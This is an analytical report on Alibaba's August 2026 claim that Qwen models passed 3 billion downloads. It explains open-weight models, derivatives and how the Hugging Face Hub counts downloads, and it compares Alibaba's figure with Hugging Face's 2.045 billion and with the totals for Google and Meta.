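# Alibaba's claim of 3 billion Qwen downloads, August 2026

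## Qwen, open-weight models and the sites that distribute them

Qwen is a family of AI models that the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. In August 2026 Alibaba said that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads and that developers had made more than 300,000 other models from it, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Hugging Face, the US company that runs the largest public site for such models, published lower figures the same week. It reported about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 and, in a passage quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, 151,448 models made from Qwen. According to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), part of the gap in downloads arises because Hugging Face counted only its own site, while Alibaba's total includes other platforms, such as Alibaba's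 ModelScope.

### Open weights, closed models and open source

A language model is, in practice, a set of files containing numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets their values. Anyone who has the weights, a short description of how they fit together, and enough computer memory can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its maker publishes the training data and code.

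The maker of a closed model keeps the model's files on its own servers. Users send text to the model through an app or an API (a connection that lets one program call another) and get an answer. Developers usually pay by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word.

Alibaba offers both open-weight and closed models under the Qwen name. Its largest current model, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters and is available only through Alibaba's API and apps, at $1.50 per million tokens sent and $4.50 per million received, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. A few weeks later, on 4 December 2026, the company released the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as designed for local use. The "35B" in its name refers to its roughly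 35 billion parameters, and "A3B" to the 3 to 4 billion that are active for any one token. The model has 256 "expert" blocks and uses eight of them at a time, plus one that is always on. Only the smaller model can add to a download count, because customers use Qwen4-Max without downloading its weights.

People who choose open weights mostly want control. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the ability to inspect and change a model, keep data private and decide how to run it, and adds that open models often give more performance for the money. But users must find the hardware and keep the system running themselves. In the developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the most common challenge was high infrastructure or computing costs, named by 27%.

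A company that serves a closed model can count every request, but one that publishes weights can usually see only that a file was downloaded. This is why download counts matter so much in arguments about who leads in open models.

Press reports and Alibaba itself usually call Qwen "open source", which strictly means more than "open weights". Open-source software comes with the source code needed to rebuild it, and the nearest equivalent for a model includes the training code and a usable account of the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, distinguishes open weights from open-source AI. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. A Swiss public consortium has released more than most, publishing the weights, data and training code of its national model.

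Weights also come with a licence. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allows commercial use, changes and redistribution with few conditions. Qwen4-35B-A3B has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). Other makers write their own terms. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, lists one September 2026 release, GLM-5.3, under a "GLM-5.3 License". But over 80% of Chinese models above 20B parameters have permissive licences, according to *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The right to redistribute matters most for what follows, because without it nobody could lawfully publish an altered copy of someone else's model.

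### Alibaba and its rivals

Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud computing company based in Hangzhou. It first released Qwen weights in 2023, and China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026) calls it the first major Chinese technology company to release a home-grown language model to the public. Qwen models now cover text, images and video.

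Qwen is usually compared with open models from two American companies, Meta and Google. Meta, the owner of Facebook, made the Llama models, which Qwen had overtaken in cumulative Hugging Face downloads by October 2025. Google publishes the Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models.

The Chinese field is more crowded. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model, and many Chinese companies began publishing weights over the following months (Hugging Face, 2026). One was MiniMax, which had previously preferred to keep its models closed. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, whose third generation appeared in July 2026. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM series.

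These companies release models of different sizes, which affects any comparison of their downloads. In 2026 Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu concentrated on very large models, while Alibaba released Qwen in a range of sizes, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Almost any recent laptop can hold a model with a billion parameters, but few people own a machine that can hold one with a trillion.

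### The Hugging Face Hub and ModelScope

Hugging Face launched in 2016, and by January 2025 its site, the Hugging Face Hub, was the largest store of machine-learning models and datasets, as Stalnaker (2025) notes in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*. It had 13 million users in 2025. By December 2026 it held more than 3 million public models, according to Hugging Face's autumn report, as cited in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

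Each model sits in a repository, which Hugging Face describes as a version-controlled folder. It holds the model's files, their past versions and a descriptive page called the model card. Its address combines an account name and a model name, as in Qwen/Qwen3.5-4B. Companies, universities and individuals create repositories, and increasingly so does software. In September 2026, clients labelled as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories, so a count of repositories is not quite a count of human projects.

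A model family has no single repository. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises publishers to give each variant a separate one, partly so that each has its own download count, and uses a Qwen release as the example to follow. Alibaba still does this. When it released Qwen4-35B-A3B, it put a compressed version in a separate repository, which appears on Qwen's *Collections* page. Another compressed copy appeared under a different account, ggml-org. Anyone who wants a download figure for Qwen therefore has to decide which of many repositories to include and add up their counts.

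ModelScope does a similar job, mainly for users in China. Alibaba (2022) announced it at Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in November 2022, with more than 300 models from the company's own research institute. Users could test models for free, fine-tune them, and run the results on Alibaba Cloud or elsewhere. An English version followed in 2024, when the site had over 5 million developers, according to *Alibaba Cloud Launches English-language Version of Open-Source AI Model Hub ModelScope*, published by Alizila, Alibaba's own news service. By April 2026 the site had 25 million users and more than 170,000 models, according to ModelScope's team.

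That last figure comes from *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which calls ModelScope neutral and non-profit and names a committee of the China Computer Federation as its co-founder. Alibaba's competitors DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot do publish there. But Alibaba also backs the site, which affects how far outsiders can check a Qwen total that includes ModelScope's downloads. Hugging Face, which has no comparable model family to promote, counts the downloads on the Hub.

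### From a download to a derivative

Suppose a developer at a small online shop wants to separate complaints from routine questions in customers' emails. She does not want to send the emails to another company, so she looks on the Hub for a model she can run herself and chooses Qwen3.5-4B.

The model suits her because it is small. Its roughly 4 billion parameters take up 8 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. Many people also choose small models. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for Qwen2.5 models of 7B parameters or fewer. So far she has only read a web page, which doesn't count as a download. If she clicks the "like" button, the model's like count goes up, and likes and visits together lift a model in the Hub's list of trending models. Likes measure attention, and people can give them without running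 the model. Qwen3.8-27B collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the site.

When a developer's script downloads Qwen/Qwen3.5-4B from the Hugging Face Hub, the repository's download count rises. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the Hub counts downloads on its own servers by logging requests for particular files. This doesn't reveal who the developer is or why they want the model. The Hub keeps one total for the past 30 days and another since the repository began, both described in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a forum post by a programmer who tracks them. If a colleague downloads the same files the next morning, the count rises again. Downloads from ModelScope don't change the Hub's count.

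The model comes with no information about the shop, so she fine-tunes it, which means training it further on new data for a particular task. She uses a few thousand old emails that staff have already sorted. The training program gives the model an email, compares its answer with the right one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the answers stop improving.

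Changing all 4 billion parameters takes far more memory than running the model, so she may well train an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that loads with the base model and changes its behaviour. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. A matrix *W* with 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns has about 6.55 million parameters. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and uses *W* + *BA* in its place, where *B* is a 2,560 by 8 matrix and *A* is an 8 by 2,560 matrix. The product *BA* is as large as *W*, so adding it can shift every number, though only in fairly simple patterns. Training only has to find the 40,960 numbers in *B* and *A*, about 0.6% as many as in *W*.

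None of these steps changes any public count. If she stops here and starts using the sorter, the shop will use a Qwen model every day, and the only sign of it on the Hub will be the original download. Nobody outside knows how many companies are in this position, and counts of models made from Qwen don't include any of them.

She decides to publish her model, uploading only the new parameters and keeping her emails private. She opens a repository under her own account and enters Qwen/Qwen3.5-4B in `base_model`, an optional field in the model card. The Hub uses this entry to work out how the two models are related. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four possible relations: fine-tune, adapter, quantized version and merge (a combination of two or more existing models). A published model of any of these kinds is a derivative model. Her upload adds one to both Qwen's count of derivatives and the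 number of public models on the Hub. If neither she nor her software fills in the field, the repository still exists, but nothing formally links it to Qwen.

Her repository has its own download count, which starts at zero. If she published a complete fine-tuned model, each download adds to her count but not to Alibaba's. An adapter doesn't work without the base model, so a user who doesn't already have Qwen3.5-4B has to download both, which raises both counts.

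A few days later a stranger quantizes her complete model, storing its parameters at lower precision so that it needs less memory. Typically a program divides the parameters into small blocks, saves one scale for each block, and rounds every parameter to one of the 16 values that four bits can express. Her model shrinks from eight gigabytes to a little over two and loses some accuracy. The same method shrinks the 35 billion parameters of Qwen4-35B-A3B from 70 gigabytes to about 18, so the model can run on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 put this selling point in its headline, *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026).

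The stranger saves the result as a GGUF file and uploads it to another repository. GGUF is a file format for running models, usually quantized ones, on local machines with tools such as llama.cpp. Some accounts publish such files on a large scale. Unsloth, a community account that specialises in quantized and ready-to-tune versions, was the third-largest source in Hugging Face's August ranking of derivatives.

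The new repository lists the shop developer's model as its base, so it counts as a derivative of her model. It also counts as a derivative of Qwen if the person counting includes derivatives of derivatives. These chains can be long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on the Hub, traced them as family trees and found sprawling families that varied widely in size and shape.

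Most people who want to run the email sorter on a laptop will now download the GGUF file, and those downloads are counted under the stranger's account, not in Alibaba's repositories. Developers unaffiliated with a company or institution accounted for 17% of Hub downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Hugging Face says much of what they publish is quantized or adapted versions of other people's models.

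## What Alibaba announced

Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-27B on the evening of 14 August 2026. A short article on the release, 华尔街见闻's *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次*, reported more than 3 billion Qwen downloads worldwide, more than 460 open models and more than 300,000 derivatives. It attributed all three figures to "public data" without naming the source. The English version, Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen3.8, Qwen Large Language Model Surpasses 3 Billion Global Downloads* (2026), is time-stamped 17:44 that day.

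Most of the coverage outside China followed a Bloomberg story, which Fortune carried on the evening of 15 August, New York time. Rai wrote in the story that Alibaba's models had "accumulated more than 3 billion global downloads in the past six months", but gave no source for that figure. In the next paragraph, she expressly credited two other numbers, the 460 models and the 300,000 derivatives, to an emailed statement from Alibaba. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* and eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) both attribute the 3 billion to the same email. That is probably where it came from, since Hugging Face's report has a lower number.

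The claim refers to Qwen models that developers download. Downloads of the Qwen app, a consumer assistant, are counted separately. The app passed 10 million downloads in its first week in November 2025, according to TechBriefly (2025).

On 20 August, the day it reported quarterly results, Alibaba published a summary of them on its website. It wrote that "to date" the Qwen series had more than 3 billion downloads globally and more than 300,000 derivative models (Alibaba, 2026). The summary is the nearest thing to a first-hand source for the claim, and it does not describe how the downloads were counted. Alibaba did not name the sites it had counted, give the date the count began, or explain whether the total covers only the repositories in its own accounts or also the quantized copies that other people publish.

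The sentence appears in a passage about turning developers' adoption of Qwen into cloud revenue. The same page mentions that Morgan Stanley chose Alibaba as a "Top Pick". Alibaba was addressing investors, so it had good reason to choose the largest figure it could defend.

Alibaba's formal results, filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange on the same day, do not include a download figure. The section on models in Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) is a single paragraph, mostly about the capabilities of the flagship Qwen3.8-Max. The equivalent filing five months earlier did include a download figure, but the omission may only reflect the shorter section. The 3 billion figure comes from an email and a web page, and neither includes an explanation of how downloads were counted.

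### Six months or all time

News outlets reported two versions of the claim. In Bloomberg's, developers downloaded Qwen models 3 billion times in six months. In the other, 3 billion is the total since Alibaba began publishing weights in 2023. eWeek reported 3 billion "cumulative downloads across platforms", and Cheng Yu, writing on China Daily's website, also called the figure cumulative and said it covered all platforms. Neither mentioned a six-month period.

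The versions imply very different rates of growth. Three billion downloads in six months would average 500 million a month, more than three times the 153.6 million that Gizmochina (2026) reported for February. That would mean use of Qwen had grown very rapidly over the spring and summer. Three billion since 2023 is compatible with much steadier growth, and little can be inferred from it about any particular month.

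The choice also affects the comparison with Meta and Google. Rai set the 3 billion beside Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta. The Qwen figure is about seven times Google's, but if it is a lifetime total, it covers more than three years of downloads on several sites, while Google's covers seven months on one. Hugging Face's 2026 figure for Qwen, about 2.045 billion, is roughly five times Google's.

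The evidence favors the cumulative version over the six-month one. Alibaba itself wrote "to date", and 华尔街见闻 used a Chinese phrase meaning total downloads (下载总量) before Fortune carried the Bloomberg story. Alibaba had also already claimed 1 billion downloads in January, so another 3 billion since February would have taken the total past 4 billion. Alibaba is unlikely to have understated that to investors as "more than 3 billion".

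The six-month period may still have come from Alibaba. In *阿里Qwen开源模型半年下载量突破30亿次，登顶全球首位*, the Chinese technology writer 钟 (2026) attributed it to an official company announcement, though he may have been following Bloomberg. Without the email, we can't tell whether Alibaba worded its claim loosely or Bloomberg misread it. Rai used "accumulated" and "in the past six months" in the same sentence, which would fit either explanation.

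### How the claim became Hugging Face's

Hugging Face published its report on open models on 14 August, and Rai quoted it several times. Within two days, other outlets were citing the report as the source of Alibaba's number. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed 3 billion downloads in six months to Hugging Face. Zhang added that Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million were for "the same period", but Hugging Face's figures cover the first seven months of the year.

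Other outlets repeated the error. In South Korea, *구글·메타 제쳤다"⋯中 알리바바 AI '큐웬', 6개월 만에 다운로드 30억회 돌파* (설, 2026) cited Bloomberg as saying that Hugging Face's report had put Qwen above 3 billion downloads. it-daily's *Dominance in open-source AI* credited "analyses" by Hugging Face and changed the 300,000 derivative models to 300,000 derivative applications, which suggests finished products. Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* combined the claims, reporting 3 billion "cumulative downloads over six months" and saying that Qwen had overtaken Meta and Google on Hugging Face.

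The articles also quote Hugging Face differently. Rai quoted it as describing Qwen as "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing a model. Zhang's article, also using quotation marks, called Qwen "embedded in the default workflow", and it-daily's called it "an integral part of developers' standard workflow". Differences like these usually arise when a writer translates a quotation back into English from another language. They suggest that at least some of the articles were based on other articles rather than the report, which gives the figure as 2.045 billion.

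The mistake is easy to understand, because Rai's first paragraph has no source and the report is the only document she describes at any length. But the mistake made a company's claim about itself look like a measurement by the site that hosts the files. Someone who searched for the number a week later would have found outlets in several countries that seemed to confirm it on Hugging Face's authority, when all of them were repeating one email.

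TNW did distinguish Alibaba's figure from Hugging Face's and noted that Alibaba's was higher, but it wrongly called the headline number "about a third larger". Alibaba's 3 billion is about 47% larger than Hugging Face's 2.045 billion, which is about a third smaller than Alibaba's figure.

### Earlier milestones

Alibaba had been publishing figures like these for more than a year, and they don't all come from the same count. Alibaba Cloud gave a figure for October 2025. The Qwen team gave others to the news agency Xinhua, whose report China Daily carried. Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026), a formal source filed in March, also gives a figure for January. KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* credited its numbers to Hugging Face.

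| Date | Downloads | Derivative models | Open Qwen models | Who gave or reported the figures | Site named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | over 100,000 | over 200 | Alibaba | – |
| 31 October 2025 | – | over 180,000 | – | Alibaba Cloud | Hugging Face |
| 15 December 2025 | over 600 million | – | – | TechBriefly | – |
| 13 January 2026 | 700 million | over 180,000 | nearly 400 | Qwen team, in China Daily | Hugging Face |
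| 21 January 2026 | over 1 billion | – | – | Alibaba | Hugging Face |
| 22 January 2026 | over 1 billion | over 200,000 | – | KrASIA, crediting Hugging Face | – |
| March 2026 | about 942 million | – | – | Gizmochina | – |
| August 2026 | over 3 billion | over 300,000 | over 460 | Alibaba; Rai for the 460 | – |

The reported download figures are inconsistent. In January the total rose from 700 million to more than 1 billion within days. On 12 January, *Alibaba Cloud's Qwen Hits 700 Million Downloads, Developers Swarm* (Lahiri, 2026) linked the lower figure to research that the consultancy AIBase had published the previous Friday, 9 January, using Hugging Face data. If that figure was correct on 9 January, Qwen needed 300 million more downloads in the next twelve days. That is 25 million a day, compared with about 5.5 million a day based on Gizmochina's figure for February.

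Gizmochina reported about 942 million Qwen downloads in March, fewer than the billion that Alibaba said it had passed on 21 January. A cumulative total should not shrink, so the two numbers probably come from different counts. Subtracting February's 153.6 million from 942 million leaves about 790 million for the end of January, assuming that the March figure runs only to the start of the month. That estimate fits the earlier totals of 600 million in mid-December and 700 million in early January better than Alibaba's billion does.

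Alibaba's billion may have included repositories that the other count left out, such as older models, compressed versions or models for images and speech. Or the 700 million may already have been out of date when the Qwen team gave it to Xinhua. Alibaba did not explain the jump, and the filing has only one sentence on downloads. The difference also affects August's claim, because Qwen's measured growth since January depends on whether the starting figure is 700 million or 1 billion.

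The figures for derivative models have a milder version of the same problem. The Qwen team's January figure of "more than 180,000" repeats Alibaba Cloud's figure for the end of October, so it was probably about ten weeks old. KrASIA reported that developers were making about 200 new Qwen-based models a day. At that pace the total would have reached about 240,000 by mid-August, and reaching 300,000 required nearly 500 a day. The pace may have more than doubled, but part of the increase may come from counting more sites, because Alibaba Cloud's figure was explicitly for Hugging Face and the August figure doesn't specify a site. Hugging Face's own count of Qwen derivatives in August was 151,448, which is lower than Alibaba Cloud's figure for the same site ten months earlier.

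### What outsiders can check

Alibaba gave less information about its claims as they grew. In its March filing it named Hugging Face as the site and 21 January as the date, so anyone who had saved the site's counters that day could check the figure of one billion. It gave no site or cut-off date for the August claim. The results in the March filing were unaudited, and the exchange takes no responsibility for what companies file, but a listed company still takes more of a risk with a false number in a filing than in an email to a reporter.

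The count of 460 open models is the easiest part to verify, because each model has a public page. Anyone can also check downloads from Hugging Face, at least roughly. Downloads from Alibaba-backed ModelScope are much harder to assess, because public descriptions of the site, such as Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), tend to give the number of users and models rather than Qwen downloads.

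The email is good evidence of what Alibaba was willing to claim in public, and the company repeated most of it to investors five days later. It is weak evidence for the exact number of downloads. Some scepticism is also reasonable because TNW had earlier reported that Alibaba called Qwen3.8 the world's second-best model without offering proof. Qwen's first place in downloads does not depend on the email, since Qwen is also well ahead of Google and Meta in Hugging Face's count.

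## What Hugging Face's download logs show

Hugging Face's server logs show 2.045 billion Qwen downloads between January and July 2026. This figure is easier to trust than Alibaba's 3 billion because Hugging Face publishes its counting rules and applies them to every publisher on the Hub. But Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, and a machine can make thousands of these without anyone noticing.

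### How the Hub counts a download

The Hub measures downloads by counting requests for only a few files in each repository, which Hugging Face calls query files. A large model's weights may fill several dozen files, so counting every file would make one person fetching one model look like dozens of downloads. The default query file is `config.json`, a short text file with the model's basic dimensions, such as its number of layers. Most programs that load a model need it.

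When a developer's script loads Qwen/Qwen3.5-4B, the model in the email-sorting example, the software library it uses requests `config.json` from the Hub. The Hub's server returns the file and logs the request, which counts as one download. The library then fetches all 8 gigabytes of weights, but this doesn't add to the count.

The Hub counts both GET requests, which ask for a file, and HEAD requests, which ask only for a description of it, such as its size and version. The usual loading libraries save a copy of whatever they fetch to the local disk. When a script runs again, the library typically sends a HEAD request to check whether `config.json` has changed, finds that it hasn't, and loads the saved copy. The Hub counts this check as another download, although no part of the model was downloaded. Read literally, the rule also counts some first downloads twice, since a library may send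 a HEAD request and then a GET request for the same file.

The Hub also does not merge repeat requests from one person. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, a guide to the statistics that paying organisations can see, says that download figures "are not deduplicated by user". Its *Datasets Download Stats* says that everything one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as a single download, but the rules for models include no such window.

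Some formats have their own counting rules. Every GGUF file counts because each one is self-contained. A GGUF repository often holds the same model at several levels of precision, so someone who downloads all twenty versions in a repository adds twenty downloads, though most people take only one. For an adapter, the Hub may look for `adapter_config.json` instead. Developers of a loading library can also propose their own rule. For the NeMo library, any file ending in ".nemo" counts.

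The rules also leave out some downloads. An answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* explains that the count for a repository without a recognised query file can stay at zero even when people fetch its weights. Fetching only the weights of an ordinary model with a script doesn't count either. A company that has downloaded a model can also copy it to any number of machines without contacting the Hub again.

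The counters also change after the fact. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* reports that Qwen3.5-4B's all-time total fell from 19.7 million on 8 June 2026 to 18.0 million on 13 June, a drop of 8.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total fell 10.4% over the same five days. An all-time total should never fall. Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue its team was working on, but gave no cause. An 8.6% error would reduce Qwen's seven-month total from 2,045 million to about 1,870 million, which would not change the ranking, but the last digits of the total are unreliable.

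### How one team can produce thousands of downloads

Suppose a delivery company uses Qwen3.5-4B to sort messages from customers. Its cloud provider starts extra copies of the service when messages pile up and shuts them down afterward. Each copy starts with an empty disk, so it downloads the model from the Hub. At 120 starts a day, the service adds 3,600 downloads in 30 days.

The company's programmers also run automatic tests, which load the model afresh every time somebody changes the code. Fifty changes on each of 22 working days add another 1,100 downloads. That makes 4,700 in a month, from one team that uses one model for one purpose. (This counts one request per load. If the library sends both a HEAD and a GET request each time, the figure could be twice as high.)

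By then the team's machines have downloaded about 38 terabytes from the Hub. An engineer notices and puts the model on a shared disk for them. The traffic almost disappears, but the download count stays the same as long as the library still sends a HEAD request for `config.json` at every start. If the engineer then sets the library to work offline, the team adds nothing to the next month's count, even though the service sorts as many messages as before.

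Qwen averaged 292 million downloads a month on the Hub from January to July. About 62,000 teams like this one could produce that many, and the site had 13 million users in 2025. The example is invented, so it doesn't measure how many real Qwen downloads come from machines. But it shows why dividing 2 billion downloads by any plausible number per person would give a meaningless user count.

The public download figures for Qwen are all totals, but Alibaba could learn much more. Publishers on Hugging Face's Enterprise Plus plan can buy, as an add-on, a log of every download-related request for their models. Each entry includes the kind of request, the country, the software that sent it, and a scrambled code that stands for the user or the internet address. A publisher could use this log to separate HEAD requests from full downloads and estimate how many distinct users and addresses made them.

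### Qwen, Google and Meta in the same count

Hugging Face's summer report, *State of Open Models*, has figures for all three over the same seven months. The table's last column instead uses Alibaba's 3 billion figure for Qwen, as Rai and Zhang did.

| | Hub downloads, January–July 2026 | Monthly average | Qwen's Hub total is larger by a factor of | Alibaba's 3 billion is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
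| Qwen | 2,045 million | 292 million | – | 1.5 |
| Google | 418 million | 60 million | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Meta | 227 million | 32 million | 9.0 | 13.2 |

Only the ratios of 4.9 and 9.0 use comparable figures. Using Alibaba's larger figure inflates Qwen's lead over both companies by 47%. Qwen's lead over its Chinese rivals is even larger. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) puts Qwen's total at about 55 times Moonshot's, which implies that Moonshot has roughly 37 million downloads.

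TNW also gives a figure of 2,061 million for Qwen "including every repository". 华尔街见闻 quotes the lower figure in a passage about downloads by model size, so the extra 16 million downloads probably come from repositories that don't declare a parameter count. They are too few to be downloads of the compressed copies that other people publish. Qwen's GGUF versions alone, nearly all made by outsiders, get about 39.6 million downloads a month. So either both totals include outsiders' copies or, more likely, neither does.

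It is less clear what "Google" and "Meta" cover, because each company's models are spread across several accounts on the Hub. Google's Gemma models are under google, but BERT, a 2018 Google language model that programmers still use heavily, is under google-bert. Meta's Llama models are under meta-llama, and its older models are under facebook and FacebookAI. Rai, TNW and eWeek do not list the accounts behind the totals, and the choice of accounts could change those totals a great deal.

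BERT and its relatives learn by guessing words blanked out of a text, and the Hub files models of this type under "fill-mask". Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* analysed the 3,000 most-downloaded models as of 9 July 2026. They had 2.81 billion downloads in the previous 30 days, of which fill-mask models accounted for 7.1%, or about 200 million. The totals for Google and Meta together averaged only 92 million downloads a month, which hints that Hugging Face left out at least some of the older models.

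If it left out all fill-mask models, it missed about 1.4 billion downloads over seven months, assuming July's rate held throughout. Adding a quarter of those to Google's total would cut Qwen's lead from 4.9 times to about 2.7 times. Adding all of them, including those that belong to Meta and others, would raise Google's total to about 1.8 billion, still below Qwen's. This isn't conclusive, because Google also has old models of other types. The "five times Google" figure looks doubtful, but Qwen would probably still rank first under any reasonable choice of accounts.

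### Where the other billion downloads came from

Alibaba's total is about 955 million higher than the Hub's. Downloads from other platforms account for some of the gap, but the two totals may also cover different periods. Based on the arithmetic, the difference in periods probably accounts for more of the gap.

If the 3 billion downloads took place over six months, as in Bloomberg's version, the Hub would account for about 1.75 billion of them at its average rate for the year, leaving 1.25 billion for all other sites. That average may be too low, because downloads seem to have grown during the year. *Hugging Face Hub State 2026* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor MoClaw, gives Qwen 399.4 million downloads in what appears to be a single month, well above the average of 292 million. MoClaw is a weak source, but the upper limit on the Hub's share depends little on its figure. Hub downloads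 in any six months ending in mid-August can't exceed the full 2.045 billion plus those from the first two weeks of August, which would add less than 200 million even at MoClaw's rate. Other sites would still have to supply more than 750 million.

ModelScope is the obvious candidate for the downloads outside the Hub, since it claimed more users in April than the Hub had in 2025. Automated downloads there could run into the hundreds of millions, as they do on the Hub. The six-month version of the claim is therefore possible, but it depends on a very large number of downloads outside the Hub, and nobody has published that figure.

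If the "more than 3 billion" that Alibaba announced is a cumulative total, no such number is needed to reach it. Adding the Hub's 2.045 billion to the 1 billion Hugging Face downloads that Alibaba claimed by 21 January gives 3.05 billion. That sum counts the first three weeks of January twice and leaves out the first two weeks of August. Correcting for both gives a total between 3.0 and 3.1 billion, depending on how fast downloads were growing.

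The Hub estimate comes so close to 3 billion that it leaves hardly any room for ModelScope, though Alibaba's figure is supposed to cover all platforms. Starting instead from December's figure of over 600 million, which Dataconomy credits to a review by Interconnects, would put the Hub's total at around 2.9 billion by mid-August and leave about 100 million for other sites. Alibaba may also have counted other people's GGUF copies, which at 39.6 million downloads a month would add about 280 million in seven months. Several combinations reach 3 billion, and the public figures aren't enough to tell which is right.

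All of this assumes that Alibaba and Hugging Face counted roughly the same repositories in January and in the summer, and that revisions like June's did not change the totals much. Even so, the evidence fairly strongly favours the cumulative version. If that version is right, most of the gap between the two figures comes from downloads before 2026, and a small part from other platforms.

Alibaba could settle the question at any time by publishing ModelScope's total Qwen downloads since 2023, with the date of the count. If the cumulative version is right and Alibaba did count ModelScope, that total should be a few hundred million at most. If Bloomberg's version is right, ModelScope and the smaller sites must have served at least 750 million Qwen downloads since February.

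### Which models people and machines download

The Hub had 2.96 million public models at the end of July, most of them rarely downloaded. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, account for 99.2% of all downloads. Friedman found the same pattern among the most downloaded models, where the top 100 of his 3,000 had more than half the downloads.

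The most downloaded model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, about three-quarters as many as the entire Qwen family and nearly four times as many as Google's models. It is an embedding model, not a chatbot. It converts a sentence into a list of 384 numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A search program can use these lists to find passages about "late parcels" for someone who typed "my delivery hasn't arrived". The model has only about 23 million parameters and runs quickly on an ordinary processor, so programmers put it into many kinds of software and leave it there.

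The 1.55 billion total is consistent with the public counters. Cloudsmith (2026) recorded 142 million monthly downloads of the model at the end of January, and Friedman recorded 255.4 million in the 30 days before 9 July. The seven-month average of 221 million a month falls between them. The later count averages about a hundred downloads a second, which fits servers, test systems and scheduled jobs rather than people choosing a model on a website.

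Only one model appears in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes. By late summer, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 5,156 likes, or one for every 300,000 of its downloads in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had one like for about every 60 downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. Thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models date from 2022, and none came out in 2026.

Qwen3.8-27B came out two weeks after the Hub's seven-month count ended, so the 2.045 billion downloads don't include it. Two of the newer models that were counted, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had fewer than 29 million downloads between them by mid-June. Most of the total must come from other Qwen models, probably older and smaller ones.

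One of these is Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters. In Friedman's snapshot, it was the only text-generating model among the ten most downloaded. The nine models ranked below all-MiniLM-L6-v2 averaged 49 million downloads that month. If Qwen3-0.6B was near that average, it accounted for between an eighth and a sixth of Qwen's monthly downloads. A model that size is weak by current standards, but it loads in seconds, so it is useful for simple tasks and for checking that a program works before switching to a larger model.

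Among models across Hugging Face that declare their size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion for 1%. In 2026 alone, models above 70 billion parameters accounted for 3%. Hardware partly explains the gap, but the counting rules widen it, because a small model may start afresh on thousands of cheap machines, while a very large one tends to run on a few expensive servers that load it once and answer requests for weeks.

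Writers disagree about how much download counts show about real use. Cloudsmith, which sells tools for distributing software, calls them "the most reliable metric for real-world utility". theCUBE Research similarly argues that downloads build up around models that companies have already put into working systems. They are partly right, since a model that servers request a hundred times a second is certainly part of somebody's software. But as Friedman points out, a downloaded model may never run, or it may run on one machine and handle billions of requests, so downloads can show that a model is widely circulated without showing how much it is used.

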